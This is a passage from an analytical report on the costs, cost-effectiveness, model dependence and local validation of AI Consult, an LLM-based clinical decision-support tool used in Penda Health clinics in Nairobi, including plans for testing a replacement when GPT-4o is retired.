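Clinicians' time could matter more than any of this. If a clinical officer costs an employer $3 an hour (an assumed figure), each minute costs five cents, slightly more than the model costs per visit. The extra 3.4 minutes per visit in the error study would then cost 17 cents and cancel out the saving on antibiotics. The trial's result is more favourable, with a confidence interval whose upper limit is about one extra minute per visit.

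### The rest of the bill

In the record review, Agweyu and colleagues say their half-cent figure excludes engineering, integration, infrastructure, repeated requests, security, storage and monitoring. They calculated the trial's four-cent figure the same way, and it also excludes these costs.

The largest additional cost is probably a working electronic medical record (EMR) system. AI Consult reads what the clinician types, so a clinic that keeps paper records can't use it. The tool also needs a computer in each consulting room, reliable power and an internet connection fast enough to return advice before the patient leaves.

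Then someone has to connect the model to the EMR. Penda's clinical quality and IT staff did this with the EMR's vendor, and Korom and colleagues say it involved hundreds of design decisions. Another health system could reuse the prompt for free and learn from Penda's mistakes, but it would have to redo the work for a different EMR.

Training is a recurring cost. Treatment errors at Penda fell clearly only after it began coaching clinicians, so a budget that covers the software but not the coaching pays for a less effective tool.

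Checking the advice can cost more than producing it. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a 2026 paper, reports that expert reviewers were paid $9.17 per assessment. It calculates that even at a tenth of that rate, reviewing every answer would cost over $13 million a year if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked an LLM one question every working day. Reviewing every answer is unnecessary, but at $9.17 per assessment, having a physician check just one visit in 100 adds nine cents to the average cost of a visit, more than twice the cost of the model.

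The last item is the licence, which has no published price. Agweyu and colleagues do give terms for a demonstration system, a complete copy of the software for testing:

- a one-off set-up fee of $700
- hosting at up to $500 a month, depending on how heavily the customer uses it
- availability for up to three years from the trial's publication, so until June 2029

Applicants send Penda a one-page description of what they want to do and who will use the system. Penda and EasyClinic, the EMR's vendor, then decide whether the plan is feasible. Three years at the highest rate would cost $18,700. That price excludes the right to treat patients with the system commercially, which customers have to negotiate separately.

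### A budget for one clinic

The cost per visit has a part that stays the same for every patient and a part that shrinks as the clinic gets busier:

cost per visit = model cost per visit + (fixed monthly costs ÷ visits per month)

The commercial price is unknown, so the budget below uses the demonstration system's prices instead. It also uses the $9.17 fee for reviewing records. The other figures are assumptions, which a real clinic should replace with its own.

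| Fixed cost per month | Clinic with digital records | Clinic with paper records |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hosting, at the highest demonstration rate | $500 | $500 |
| Set-up fee of $700, spread over three years | $19 | $19 |
| Training and coaching | $100 | $100 |
| Physician's review of 20 visits | $183 | $183 |
| Four computers at $600 each, spread over four years | already has them | $50 |
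| Internet and backup power | already has them | $150 |
| Help with the change from paper, $5,400 over three years | not needed | $150 |
| **Total** | **$802** | **$1,152** |

During the record review, Penda's 16 clinics handled 78,366 visits in three months, or about 1,600 per clinic per month. The next table shows the full cost per visit, including four cents for the model, at a clinic that busy and at two quieter ones. The last column gives the cost if 16 clinics with digital records share one hosted system and its set-up fee.

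| Visits per month | Digital records | Paper records | Digital records, shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $2.71 | $3.88 | $1.09 |
| 800 | $1.04 | $1.48 | $0.43 |
| 1,600 | $0.54 | $0.76 | $0.24 |

The most uncertain figure is the $500 for software and hosting. If a single busy clinic with digital records could get both for $100 a month, its cost per visit would fall from 54 to 29 cents. If OpenAI halved its prices, the clinic would save two cents a visit. Cuts in model prices therefore matter much less to most clinics than the terms they negotiate for the software, how many patients they see and whether they can share the fixed costs.

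The paper-records column somewhat overstates the cost of AI Consult, because digital records have other uses, such as tracking stock and finding a patient's old test results. A clinic that was going to buy computers anyway shouldn't count their full cost as part of the tool's. But the budget also understates the cost by leaving out clinicians' time, extra tests, and whatever the health ministry spends on regulation and procurement.

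These figures complicate the argument that AI Consult would do the most good in places with less support than Penda. A small rural clinic with paper records and no senior clinician may have the most to gain from a second opinion, but it also has the highest cost per visit, at $3.88 in this example. Most clinics that can add the tool for a few cents resemble Penda, where the trial did not show a benefit to patients.

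### Why affordable is not the same as cost-effective

Agweyu and colleagues compare the half-cent figure with the willingness to pay for a rapid malaria test, which they cite as 20 to 50 cents in low-resource settings. They conclude that the tool costs considerably less than health systems and individuals can afford.

The studies cited for the 20 to 50 cent figure concern what patients in Ghana would pay for a test and what customers would pay at private drug shops in one district of Uganda, not what health systems pay. The comparison also counts the full price of a test but only part of AI Consult's cost. At 24 or 54 cents a visit, AI Consult would cost about as much as the test.

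A malaria test also has a clear use, because the result tells the clinician whether to treat for malaria. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the benefits of the test and the tool, and claim only that the tool's absolute cost does not look prohibitive. That is a claim about affordability, not cost-effectiveness, which depends on how much health the money buys and whether it would buy more if spent on something else.

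Economists measure cost-effectiveness by dividing the extra cost of an option by its extra benefit. The best estimate from the 2026 trial was 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. At four cents a patient, using the tool for 1,000 patients would cost $40, or $8 for each failure prevented. The table repeats the calculation for other costs and effects, including 13 fewer failures, the most favourable end of the trial's range, and 2 fewer, about what the fall in treatment errors would suggest.

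| Cost per visit | 13 fewer failures per 1,000 | 5 fewer | 2 fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 (model only) | $3 | $8 | $20 |
| $0.24 (busy clinic, shared system) | $18 | $48 | $120 |
| $0.54 (busy clinic on its own) | $42 | $108 | $270 |
| $3.88 (small clinic with paper records) | $298 | $776 | $1,940 |

The trial's range also includes an increase of one failure per 1,000 patients. If that is the true effect, the tool would not be worth buying at any price, because it would leave patients slightly worse off.

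Advocates could cite the cost per treatment error prevented, which is more favorable to the tool. In the error study, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which at four cents a visit is 56 cents per error. But most treatment errors did no detectable harm, so it is hard to say what preventing one is worth.

Treatment failure is a poor basis for spending decisions because it combines minor and fatal events. A ministry choosing between AI Consult, vaccines and more nurses needs a common measure, such as the cost of each additional year of healthy life. Nobody can calculate that from two weeks of follow-up without guessing how many of the prevented failures would have been serious.

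A country with 50 million primary care visits a year would pay $2 million for the model alone and $12 million at 24 cents a visit. It might be able to afford either, but $12 million could instead buy a lot of medicines or blood pressure machines.

### What economic evaluations exist

No full economic evaluation of AI Consult seems to have been published by December 2026, and few exist for similar tools. Agweyu and colleagues found only one economic evaluation among randomized trials of AI tools in LMICs, and it suggested that the technology was not cost-effective. The works they cite for it concern tuberculosis screening, which is very different from checking a clinician's notes, so it is weak evidence for or against the cost-effectiveness of AI Consult.

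Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health*, a review that a philanthropic funder commissioned in late 2025, is more encouraging. It surveyed 258 organisations and built rough cost-effectiveness models for some of them. The review rates the potential of tools that support clinical decisions as medium to high, especially in low- and middle-income countries, but warns that evidence on adoption and clinical impact is limited. Its estimates across all kinds of AI health tools differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and it describes the models as order-of-magnitude comparisons for deciding what to investigate further. A funder could reasonably use them to justify paying for a trial of AI Consult, but they are much too rough to justify a national purchase.

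In the World Bank's version of their study in Kano, Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries". They base this on finding no significant average improvement by their main measures, not on a calculation of cost per unit of health, though a tool with no benefit would not be cost-effective even at a low price.

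In many of Rethink Priorities' models of diagnostic and decision-support tools, most of the value came from letting clinics see more patients, and less came from greater accuracy. AI Consult, however, is meant to improve accuracy and may slow clinicians down. If visits took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, as in the error study, a clinician with a full waiting room would see about 29 patients in eight hours instead of 37. Losing those eight visits would cost the clinic far more than the dollar or so it spent on tokens. The trial suggests that the real delay is much smaller, but a clinic with long queues should time its own visits before assuming that the tool costs only four cents a patient.

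## What happens when GPT-4o is replaced

Penda can connect AI Consult to another model without rebuilding the tool. If the tool still uses GPT-4o, Penda will have to switch by 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down the last versions available to other companies' software. The existing evidence may not apply to the replacement, because every study of AI Consult tested GPT-4o and a different model may raise different alerts from the same instructions.

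### Three kinds of dependence

A health system that adopts AI Consult depends on a specific model version, the company that supplies it, and a remote connection.

The panel's ratings of red alerts and the count of treatment failures are evidence about GPT-4o's advice. If a system switches to another model, the tool keeps its name and screens, but that evidence does not apply to the new model.

The supplier sets the price and the terms of use, and decides when to withdraw a model. A health system can switch from OpenAI to a competitor, but it would then depend on that competitor's decisions and would still have to test a new model.

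AI Consult runs every check on OpenAI's computers, so its warnings stop if the internet connection fails. The only sign on the screen may be a missing green check mark, which a busy clinician could easily overlook.

The prompt is open, so a buyer can keep a copy, and OpenAI can't switch off a record system licensed from EasyClinic. But OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so nobody else can keep a copy of the model.

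### When each version of GPT-4o shuts down

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). This did not affect Penda, because AI Consult uses OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software sends text to its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a more recent list give the retirement dates for the API versions. Microsoft also sells GPT-4o through its cloud service, Azure, and sets separate retirement dates.

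| Version of GPT-4o | OpenAI's API | Microsoft Azure's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The version then used in ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 | not listed |
| May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change. It announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, only three months ahead, and did not include a reason for the shorter notice in its list. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity, but they have to negotiate this with OpenAI's sales team.

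On Azure, the customer's settings determine what happens at the deadline. According to Private DevOps, a trade site, Microsoft moves standard customers to a newer model automatically, while others get an error message. The automatic change may be more dangerous for a clinical tool, because staff will notice if the tool stops working but may not notice if its advice changes.

The replacement may not last long either. Microsoft suggests replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 but plans to retire GPT-5.1 in May 2027, less than eight months after the switch. OpenAI suggests a newer model, GPT-6 Luna.

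Neither Penda nor its partners seem to have said publicly which model AI Consult uses now. NPR reported in July 2026 that clinicians were still using the tool, but named GPT-4o only in connection with the trial.

### Which GPT-4o the trial tested

Agweyu and colleagues describe the trial's model as "GPT-4o (May 2025 release)", which can't be entirely right. OpenAI lists three versions, all from 2024 (May, August and November). The trial also enrolled its first patient on 22 April 2025, before any May 2025 release.

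The date may be a mistake for May 2024, since OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) announced the model on 13 May of that year. But OpenAI says Penda used the August 2024 version in the error study, which ended four days before the trial began, and Penda had little reason to return to an older, more expensive one. The August version is also the default when software requests "gpt-4o" without a date.

Penda may instead have used "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that OpenAI pointed to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using at the time. The model could then have changed during the trial without Penda doing anything. This is less likely, because OpenAI recommended other names for most software.

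The best guess is that the trial used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers should settle the question by publishing the model name from Penda's logs, because anyone who tests a replacement needs to know which version it would replace.

### Why replacement looks easy

Korom and colleagues call the design "model-agnostic". Penda wrote instructions instead of training its own model, so it can send them unchanged to any other model that can follow directions in English.

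Penda would keep its prompt when GPT-4o is replaced, because the prompt is a text file. This is an advantage over "fine-tuning" a model, which means training it further on the developer's own examples. Developers lose that work when the supplier retires the model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*, developers complained in 2026 about losing fine-tuned models that they had spent a lot of time adjusting.

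Newer models also do better on medical tests. On HealthBench, which scores answers in realistic health conversations against criteria written by physicians, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored twice as high as GPT-4o. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's, April 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on a harder version of the test, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access.

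The trial may underestimate what the tool would do today, which would strengthen the case for rollout. But better advice only helps if clinicians use it, and they left much of GPT-4o's good advice unused. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor". If so, a stronger model may add little, except where it catches problems that GPT-4o missed.

### What a new model could change

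Penda tuned its definitions of yellow and red to GPT-4o, and another model may apply them more strictly. A stronger model may find more gaps in a patient's history and mark them all red, as GPT-4o did in early versions of the tool.

Small changes add up because the tool checks each visit about eight times. If a proportion q of checks produce a needless red alert, and these mistakes are independent of each other, the proportion of visits with at least one is:

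1 − (1 − q)⁸

If the share of checks that interrupt the clinician rises from 2% to 4%, the share of visits with an interruption rises from 15% to 28%. A difference that looks minor in a test of single answers could therefore nearly double the number of interrupted visits.

A new model may also return answers that the EMR can't read. The prompt specifies a fixed layout, and if the model adds a friendly sentence at the start, the software may fail to find the colour. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, could use up the limit of 1,024 tokens before it reaches the answer.

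Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, and valued that speed over the better performance of reasoning models on hard questions. This trade-off may now be smaller. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well on health evaluations as its latest frontier models. But a health system can't judge a model's speed from a few trial questions, because Penda's slowdown in early 2025 appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once.

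Clinicians would also have to adjust. Those who have learned to avoid GPT-4o's red alerts may get them for different reasons with a new model, and may start to doubt alerts they had come to trust.

Nobody can tell from a new model's medical test scores whether it will raise more or fewer needless alerts than GPT-4o. It could just as well raise fewer, so none of this is a reason to keep GPT-4o, even if that were possible.

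Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results are specific to one model. They expect newer versions to reason better and have better safety filtering, and they describe the trial as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". Anyone who sets aside the lack of a proven benefit because GPT-4o is old can't also rely on the absence of serious harm among the 4,693 patients seen with GPT-4o.

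The 2026 trial took 14 months from its first patient to publication. OpenAI released the first version of GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. A larger trial that takes two or three years will probably also report on a model that is no longer available, unless the researchers plan for a change of model partway through.

### How five other models did on Kenyan cases

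The best local evidence on alternatives to GPT-4o is *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), by Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, including Ambrose Agweyu and Bilal Mateen. It compared 51 Kenyan clinicians with five models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It did not test GPT-4o.

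In workshops and online, 145 nurses from three counties wrote 7,606 clinical scenarios based on their work. The researchers removed unsuitable scenarios and poor or incomplete clinician answers, then drew a random sample of 507 from the remaining 5,107. The sample covered 12 areas of nursing, including child health, emergencies, mental health and palliative care.

The clinicians were all medical graduates, unlike Penda's clinical officers, and more than half had under a year's experience. They wrote their answers by hand, as if advising a nurse. The models got the same cases with an instruction to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya. Six Kenyan family physicians, who were not told where each answer came from, scored the answers from 1 to 5 in 11 areas. These are the average scores:

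| What the physicians scored | Clinicians | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Leaving out little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Understanding the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
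| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Including little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoiding demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

In the remaining area, attention to local culture and resources, the clinicians averaged 4.33 and o3 averaged 4.86. o3 had the highest average in most areas, but the five models' uncertainty ranges mostly overlapped. An answer from an OpenAI or Gemini model cost less than two cents, while a clinician's answer cost about $3 in paid time.

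The models scored much higher than the clinicians, but the comparison favoured the models. The typical clinician wrote 100 words, while the typical model answer ran from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini. Longer answers can include more of what a grader might look for, whereas a doctor advising a trained nurse can reasonably leave out what the nurse already knows. Length and style may also have revealed which answers came from a model. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn against reading the scores as evidence that models perform better in real care.

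The similarity among the models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about the same answer. Their agreement on the models' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.40 (0 is chance level), depending on the model and the area. This kind of statistic tends to be low when most answers score 4 or 5, but scores that close together also gave the test little power to separate a good model from a slightly better one.

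Written cases leave out the examination, the patient's replies and the pressure of a full waiting room. These were also single questions in English, so they did not test conversations or Swahili. The models in this study gave advice from scratch, whereas AI Consult has to judge a clinician's notes and avoid interrupting when the notes are fine, so a model could score 4.7 here and still raise unnecessary red alerts on half of visits.

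All five models were about a year old when the results came out, and newer ones have superseded them. OpenAI will shut down o3 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on the same day as the last version of GPT-4o. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can give the same 507 cases to newer models, although physicians would still need to grade the answers.

### How to test a replacement

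OpenAI advises developers to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. A clinical tool needs a more thorough test, but Penda already has most of what that requires.

Penda logs clinicians' notes and the model's answers, so it can start by sending old notes to a new model and seeing which alerts change. The most useful records are the 18,990 visits in the error study in which clinicians didn't have the tool. GPT-4o checked those notes and its answers were saved, but clinicians never saw its warnings, so the warnings couldn't affect what they wrote next. Penda should add cases in which a mistake would be serious, such as the young adult with chest pain who died and the patient given a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

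GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answer to the same notes, so some differences between its answers and its replacement's will be due to chance. To measure how many, Penda needs to send a sample of notes to GPT-4o twice before the model is shut down.

Next it should compare the alerts one by one, because totals can mislead. The figures below are invented for illustration and cover 10,000 checks.

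| | New model: red | New model: not red |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o: red** | 600 | 400 |
| **GPT-4o: not red** | 400 | 8,600 |

The new model drops 400 of the old model's 1,000 red alerts and adds 400 different ones, so a manager who looked only at the total would see no change.

Physicians then have to decide which model was right in those 800 cases, without knowing which model gave which answer. Reviewing each case once would cost about $7,300 at the rate paid in the Rwandan study, $9.17 per assessment. The lost warnings matter most. If physicians reviewed 300 of them and found none that could have prevented serious harm, the share that could have is probably below 1%. Physicians should also read some of the checks on which the models agreed, since both may have missed the same problem.

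Other models could help with the reading. In the error study, GPT-4.1 and o3 agreed with physicians about errors in history taking slightly more often than two physicians agreed with each other. But a grader may score a new model too highly if the two are similar, so physicians should check a sample of the grader's decisions. Anyone who planned to use GPT-4.1 and o3 as graders again will also have to replace them.

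After the replay, the new model can run silently in live visits, using the "shadow mode" that Penda built into version 2. This would reveal slow answers, broken formatting and failures at busy times without harming patients, because the alerts stay hidden. The new model should have to meet limits that Penda sets beforehand, for example on the share of visits with a red alert and the share of answers that arrive within three seconds.

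Silent running can't show how clinicians will react to the new model, so the last step is to release it to a few clinicians and then to more. If Penda chose the first group at random, it could compare their notes and unresolved red alerts with those of colleagues still using the old model. Penda would also need to be able to switch back, which is possible only if the old model is still available.

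Three months is enough for all this only if the stored visits, the reviewers and the silent mode are ready before the notice arrives. In a worldwide rollout, all health systems using the same model would face the same deadline. They could share the replay and much of the physicians' work, but each would need its own silent run because speed and note-taking differ between them. After the release, somebody has to keep monitoring the tool.

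### Models that a health system can keep

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can run such an "open-weight" model and keep using the same version for as long as they like. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, scored close to the closed models on the Kenyan cases.

An open-weight model solves the problem of forced replacement if the health system runs it on a computer it controls. A health system that rents the model from a cloud company can still lose access when the company withdraws it. Microsoft, for example, scheduled DeepSeek-R1's removal from Azure for August 2026. The health system could then run the identical model somewhere else, which GPT-4o's customers cannot do.

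Running the model locally also keeps patients' notes inside the clinic or the country. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that closed models send data to outside servers, which makes it harder to protect confidentiality, follow local data laws and audit the system.

Their study provides evidence about the quality of the models' answers, but not about running them in a clinic. The researchers used both open-weight models through Hugging Face, an online hosting service, paying a flat $9 a month for DeepSeek-R1 and $2.50 an hour for a server running MedGemma. Running the MedGemma server all year would cost about $22,000, somewhat more than Penda's estimated bill for GPT-4o, although several clinics could share the server.

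DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a type Penda avoided because of the delay, and it is far too large for an ordinary office computer. MedGemma is smaller and trained for medicine, and Mwaniki and colleagues think it could run on modest hardware. None of the three studies of AI Consult used either model, so nobody has shown that they follow Penda's colour rules or answer within three seconds when a whole network of clinics is busy.

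Someone also has to secure and repair the server that runs a local model, and decide when the model is too old. A small clinic may find this harder than paying OpenAI. A local model would not make AI Consult work offline at Penda, because the EMR is in the cloud. A clinic would need a local record system too if it wanted to keep checking notes during an internet outage.

A sensible compromise for a large health system may be to use a commercial model day to day and keep a tested open-weight model ready as a backup. If the supplier withdrew the commercial model at short notice, the health system could switch to the backup, whose alerts its own physicians would already have reviewed.

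## What must be tested before other health systems use it

All the evidence on AI Consult in live use comes from one company's clinics. Another health system would have to test whether the advice suits its patients and whether its clinicians can act on it. It could test both in a few clinics within months. Testing whether patients do better with the tool requires many more clinics, but a health system can do this while it introduces the tool, if it chooses at random which clinics start first.

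### What Penda had that most clinics lack

Penda had kept digital records for more than seven years when version 2 went live. A clinical officer who accepted a suggestion to test for anaemia could send the patient to an on-site laboratory and then to Penda's pharmacy for iron tablets. In the record review, Agweyu and colleagues also mention imaging and regular training. More than half of the visits in the 2025 error study were by patients with insurance, who can more easily agree to a test.

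Penda also had staff to manage the tool. According to Korom and colleagues, its clinical leaders could look up the notes, alerts and final records for more than 8,000 model calls a day, and used them to decide whom to coach. A clinic without a quality team would have nobody to do this.

In the first month, Penda changed the prompt so that AI Consult would not ask for tests Penda's clinics don't offer. With the same prompt, a clinic with a smaller laboratory would get some advice it can't follow, and a clinic with a larger one might not be reminded of tests it does have.

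### Whether weaker clinics would gain more or less

The case for a larger gain, which Agweyu and colleagues raise in the trial paper, is that a clinic that makes more mistakes gives the tool more to catch. The record review lends this some support. Physicians rated clinicians' first notes, before AI Consult had commented, and also looked for anything in them that could endanger the patient:

| Quality of the first note | Visits | Share with a safety concern |
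|---|---|---|
| High | 250 | 14% |
| Acceptable | 878 | 35% |
| Needs significant improvement | 279 | 58% |
| Totally inadequate | 62 | 63% |

The same physicians rated both the notes and the care, so a sparse note may have made the care look more dangerous than it was. Still, they rated care as much more dangerous when the notes were worse, and clinics with worse notes than Penda's probably have more dangerous plans too.

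Clinicians with less training may also gain more from an LLM's help. Agweyu and colleagues cite a Google study with simulated patients in which nurse practitioners and physician associates, helped by an LLM, appeared to do better than physicians, who had more training but also more confidence in their own plans. But simulated patients don't face practical obstacles to treatment, such as a pharmacy being out of stock.

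Weaker clinics might instead gain less, because they can do less with good advice. The best evidence for this is the trial of oxygen monitors and decision support in India and Tanzania, where clinicians referred more very sick children but few of the children got oxygen. The tool also has less information to use when clinicians' notes are sparse. In the Nigerian study, where the health workers had less training than Penda's, the physicians who examined the patients saw little improvement.

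Suppose a clinic makes twice as many preventable errors as Penda, and its clinicians accept the same share of warnings. By a rough calculation, the tool would prevent more errors there than at Penda only if patients could get the recommended care more than half as often as Penda's patients can. If Penda can carry out 90% of the advice its clinicians accept, the other clinic would have to carry out more than 45%. A clinic that usually has common medicines and a few basic tests might manage that, but one that runs out of antibiotics every month might not.

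A weak clinic may also have cheaper ways to improve. Penda's adherence to guidelines had already more than doubled with simple automatic reminders and other quality-improvement work. Such reminders might provide some of AI Consult's benefit at a weak clinic, and they need no outside model and always give the same answer. A fair test there would compare AI Consult against both reminders and no intervention.

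I think there is too little evidence to favour either prediction. The 2026 trial can't show which is right, because its 16 clinics had the same software, training and supplies.

### Advice that is wrong for the place

Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, and healthy people at that altitude have slightly less oxygen in their blood. In the record review, GPT-4o flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal in Nairobi. A clinician who believed the warning might refer a healthy child or look for a lung disease the patient doesn't have. Version 2 checks every visit, so a wrong cut-off in its instructions could produce the same false warning for every patient with that reading. A cut-off that suits Nairobi would also be wrong for a clinic on the coast.

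The reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of the 1,469 answers (3.4%). In 14 of these, the model misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation, such as "FGC" (fair general condition). In eight, it contradicted the clinician's notes, and in another eight it misinterpreted a measurement, such as the oxygen reading. For the other 20, the reviewers did not explain the problem clearly enough to classify it.

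The model also suggested tests the clinics could not do and medicines not on local lists. Obong'o and colleagues interviewed clinicians who had noticed the same problem. One said the tool might classify Zefcolin, a Kenyan cough syrup, as an antibiotic. Another said its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes medicines sometimes differed from the Kenyan protocol.

Yet the reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 answers (99%) followed local guidelines. Both findings can be true because the 99% includes answers that only "mostly" followed the guidelines, so a long answer could count as a success even if one of its suggestions was wrong for Kenya. A national guideline can also recommend a medicine that a particular clinic doesn't stock.

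The review's figures on patients' circumstances look just as good but rest on fewer cases. In 1,153 visits, nothing in the record called for adapting the answer to the patient's culture, income or access to care. The model adapted fully in 309 of the other 316 visits. That is an impressive result for a general-purpose model, but far more patients would need such adjustments in a poor rural district.

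Agweyu and colleagues argue that the few answers that don't fit local conditions make clinicians lose trust in the tool and then ignore its good advice. This is plausible, but the interviews show only that clinicians noticed the errors and disliked them. Penda could use its logs to check whether clinicians respond to fewer red alerts in the days after one that didn't fit local conditions.

Each local rule added to the prompt to correct the model's advice needs its own check for side effects. According to Obong'o and colleagues, Penda's technology team found that too many instructions made the model's answers narrower and less accurate. In one case from the record review, the advice reflected the wording of the prompt more than what the patient needed.

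### What Penda's staff said about using it

In February 2026, Obong'o and colleagues published a study of clinicians' experience with version 1. It covers the logs of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024 and includes 42 staff from eight of the 16 clinics: 26 clinical officers, ten clinic managers, four nurses, a quality manager and a business analyst.

Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits, but slowly at first. Clinicians used it 1,871 times in February and 3,164 times in April, then 14,939 times in July and 20,085 times in September. A three-month pilot would have led Penda to conclude that clinicians had little interest. Seven interviewees said they had been sceptical at first or had feared that the tool would replace them, and one clinician described attending more than three training sessions. Version 2 runs without clinicians asking for it, but they left most of its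 red alerts unresolved during the first month, so it needs a long pilot too.

Unreliable internet was one of the main complaints. It often delayed the tool's answers, and sometimes the whole system hung. Penda has better infrastructure than most Kenyan clinics, as the researchers point out, so the problem is likely to be worse elsewhere. They set out conditions for using the tool in similar settings:

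- reliable electricity, enough computers, a good internet connection and a plan for outages
- digital records of vital signs, history, examination, tests and prescriptions
- advice that follows local guidelines and allows for what the clinic has
- software that adds few steps and doesn't rely on clinicians asking for help
- training and technical support that continue after the launch

These requirements are sensible, but they come from a network that already met most of them. Nobody has tried AI Consult in a clinic that lacks them, so we don't know which ones a clinic could do without. Obong'o and colleagues accept that, for the same reason, they may have missed important barriers. They did not measure patients' outcomes, and two of them work for Penda.

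### How LLMs did on questions from Rwandan villages

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* tested LLMs on questions from a setting much less like Penda's clinics. In four districts of Rwanda, 101 community health workers used a phone app to record 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses rejected 1,534 as unclear or incomplete, leaving 5,609.

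Rwandan doctors and nurses wrote answers to the questions, and so did five LLMs. Local experts then scored the answers to a random sample of 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including safety and understanding of the local context. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the experts' scores stayed too far apart. These are the models' average scores in English:

| Model | Average score |
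|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

All five models did better than the clinicians. Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. The experts seemed to prefer the models' longer answers, as in the later Kenyan comparison of models with clinicians.

The whole test was in Kinyarwanda for 105 of the questions. Meditron, a model trained for medicine, produced nothing usable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English and still beat the clinicians. GPT-4o's score may have dropped by more. Its average over both languages was 4.48, and if that figure pools all the questions, its score in Kinyarwanda was about 4.29.

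The English and Kinyarwanda scores come from different questions, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty. The models also had an easier task than they would in a village, because linguists had corrected the transcripts. Without such corrections, software can get the words wrong before any medical reasoning begins. Okumu (2026), in *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*, describes trying a foreign AI scribe in Kenya. When a mother switched between Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang, the scribe produced a confident transcript that was almost entirely wrong.

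AI Consult avoids this problem at Penda because the clinician listens to the patient and types the notes. But health systems whose clinicians write in French or Portuguese would need to translate Penda's English instructions and examples and retune the colours. Meditron's failure also matters to any health system that wants an open-weight model as a backup, since a model that does fairly well in English can be useless in the clinic's language.

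The study supports testing GPT-4o and similar models in Rwanda, but it does not support using AI Consult there. The models in the study answered single questions from people who wanted advice, whereas AI Consult must decide when to interrupt a clinician who hasn't asked for it.

### Five stages of local validation

In October 2024, PATH's *Can AI improve health care delivery in Africa?* called dropping a tool from a rich country into a poor setting "at best naive, and at worst negligent". The same objection applies, less strongly, to moving a tool from a private network in Nairobi to a public clinic in a remote district.

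The World Health Organization has called for local evaluation in real clinics before wide deployment, as Agweyu and colleagues note, and Obong’o and colleagues recommend checking readiness and introducing the tool in phases. Combined with Penda's own methods, this suggests five stages:

| Stage | Question it answers | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness check | Can the clinic run the tool and act on its advice? | Notes are on paper, or basic tests and medicines are usually missing |
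| Adaptation to guidelines and formulary | Does the advice fit national rules and local supplies? | Physicians still find unsafe or impossible advice in test cases |
| Silent running | Is the advice right for these patients, and fast enough? | Too many red alerts are wrong, or answers arrive too late |
| Supervised pilot | What do clinicians do with the advice? | Bad advice reaches patients, or clinicians ignore alerts even after coaching |
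| Controlled rollout | Do patients do better? | Treatment failures or serious harms increase |

To check a clinic's readiness, somebody should visit on several ordinary days, time the internet connection at the busiest hour, count the power cuts and list what is out of stock. For a sample of recent patients, they can then check whether the clinic could have provided the tests and medicines that a good clinician would have ordered. That gives an early estimate of which side of the break-even point the clinic is on.

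**Adaptation to guidelines and formulary.** A formulary is the list of medicines that a health system supplies. Local physicians should go through Penda's prompt line by line, replace the Kenyan guidelines and adjust for factors such as altitude. They should then write test cases with local abbreviations and brand names, including some in which the clinician's plan is fine and the tool should return a green check mark.

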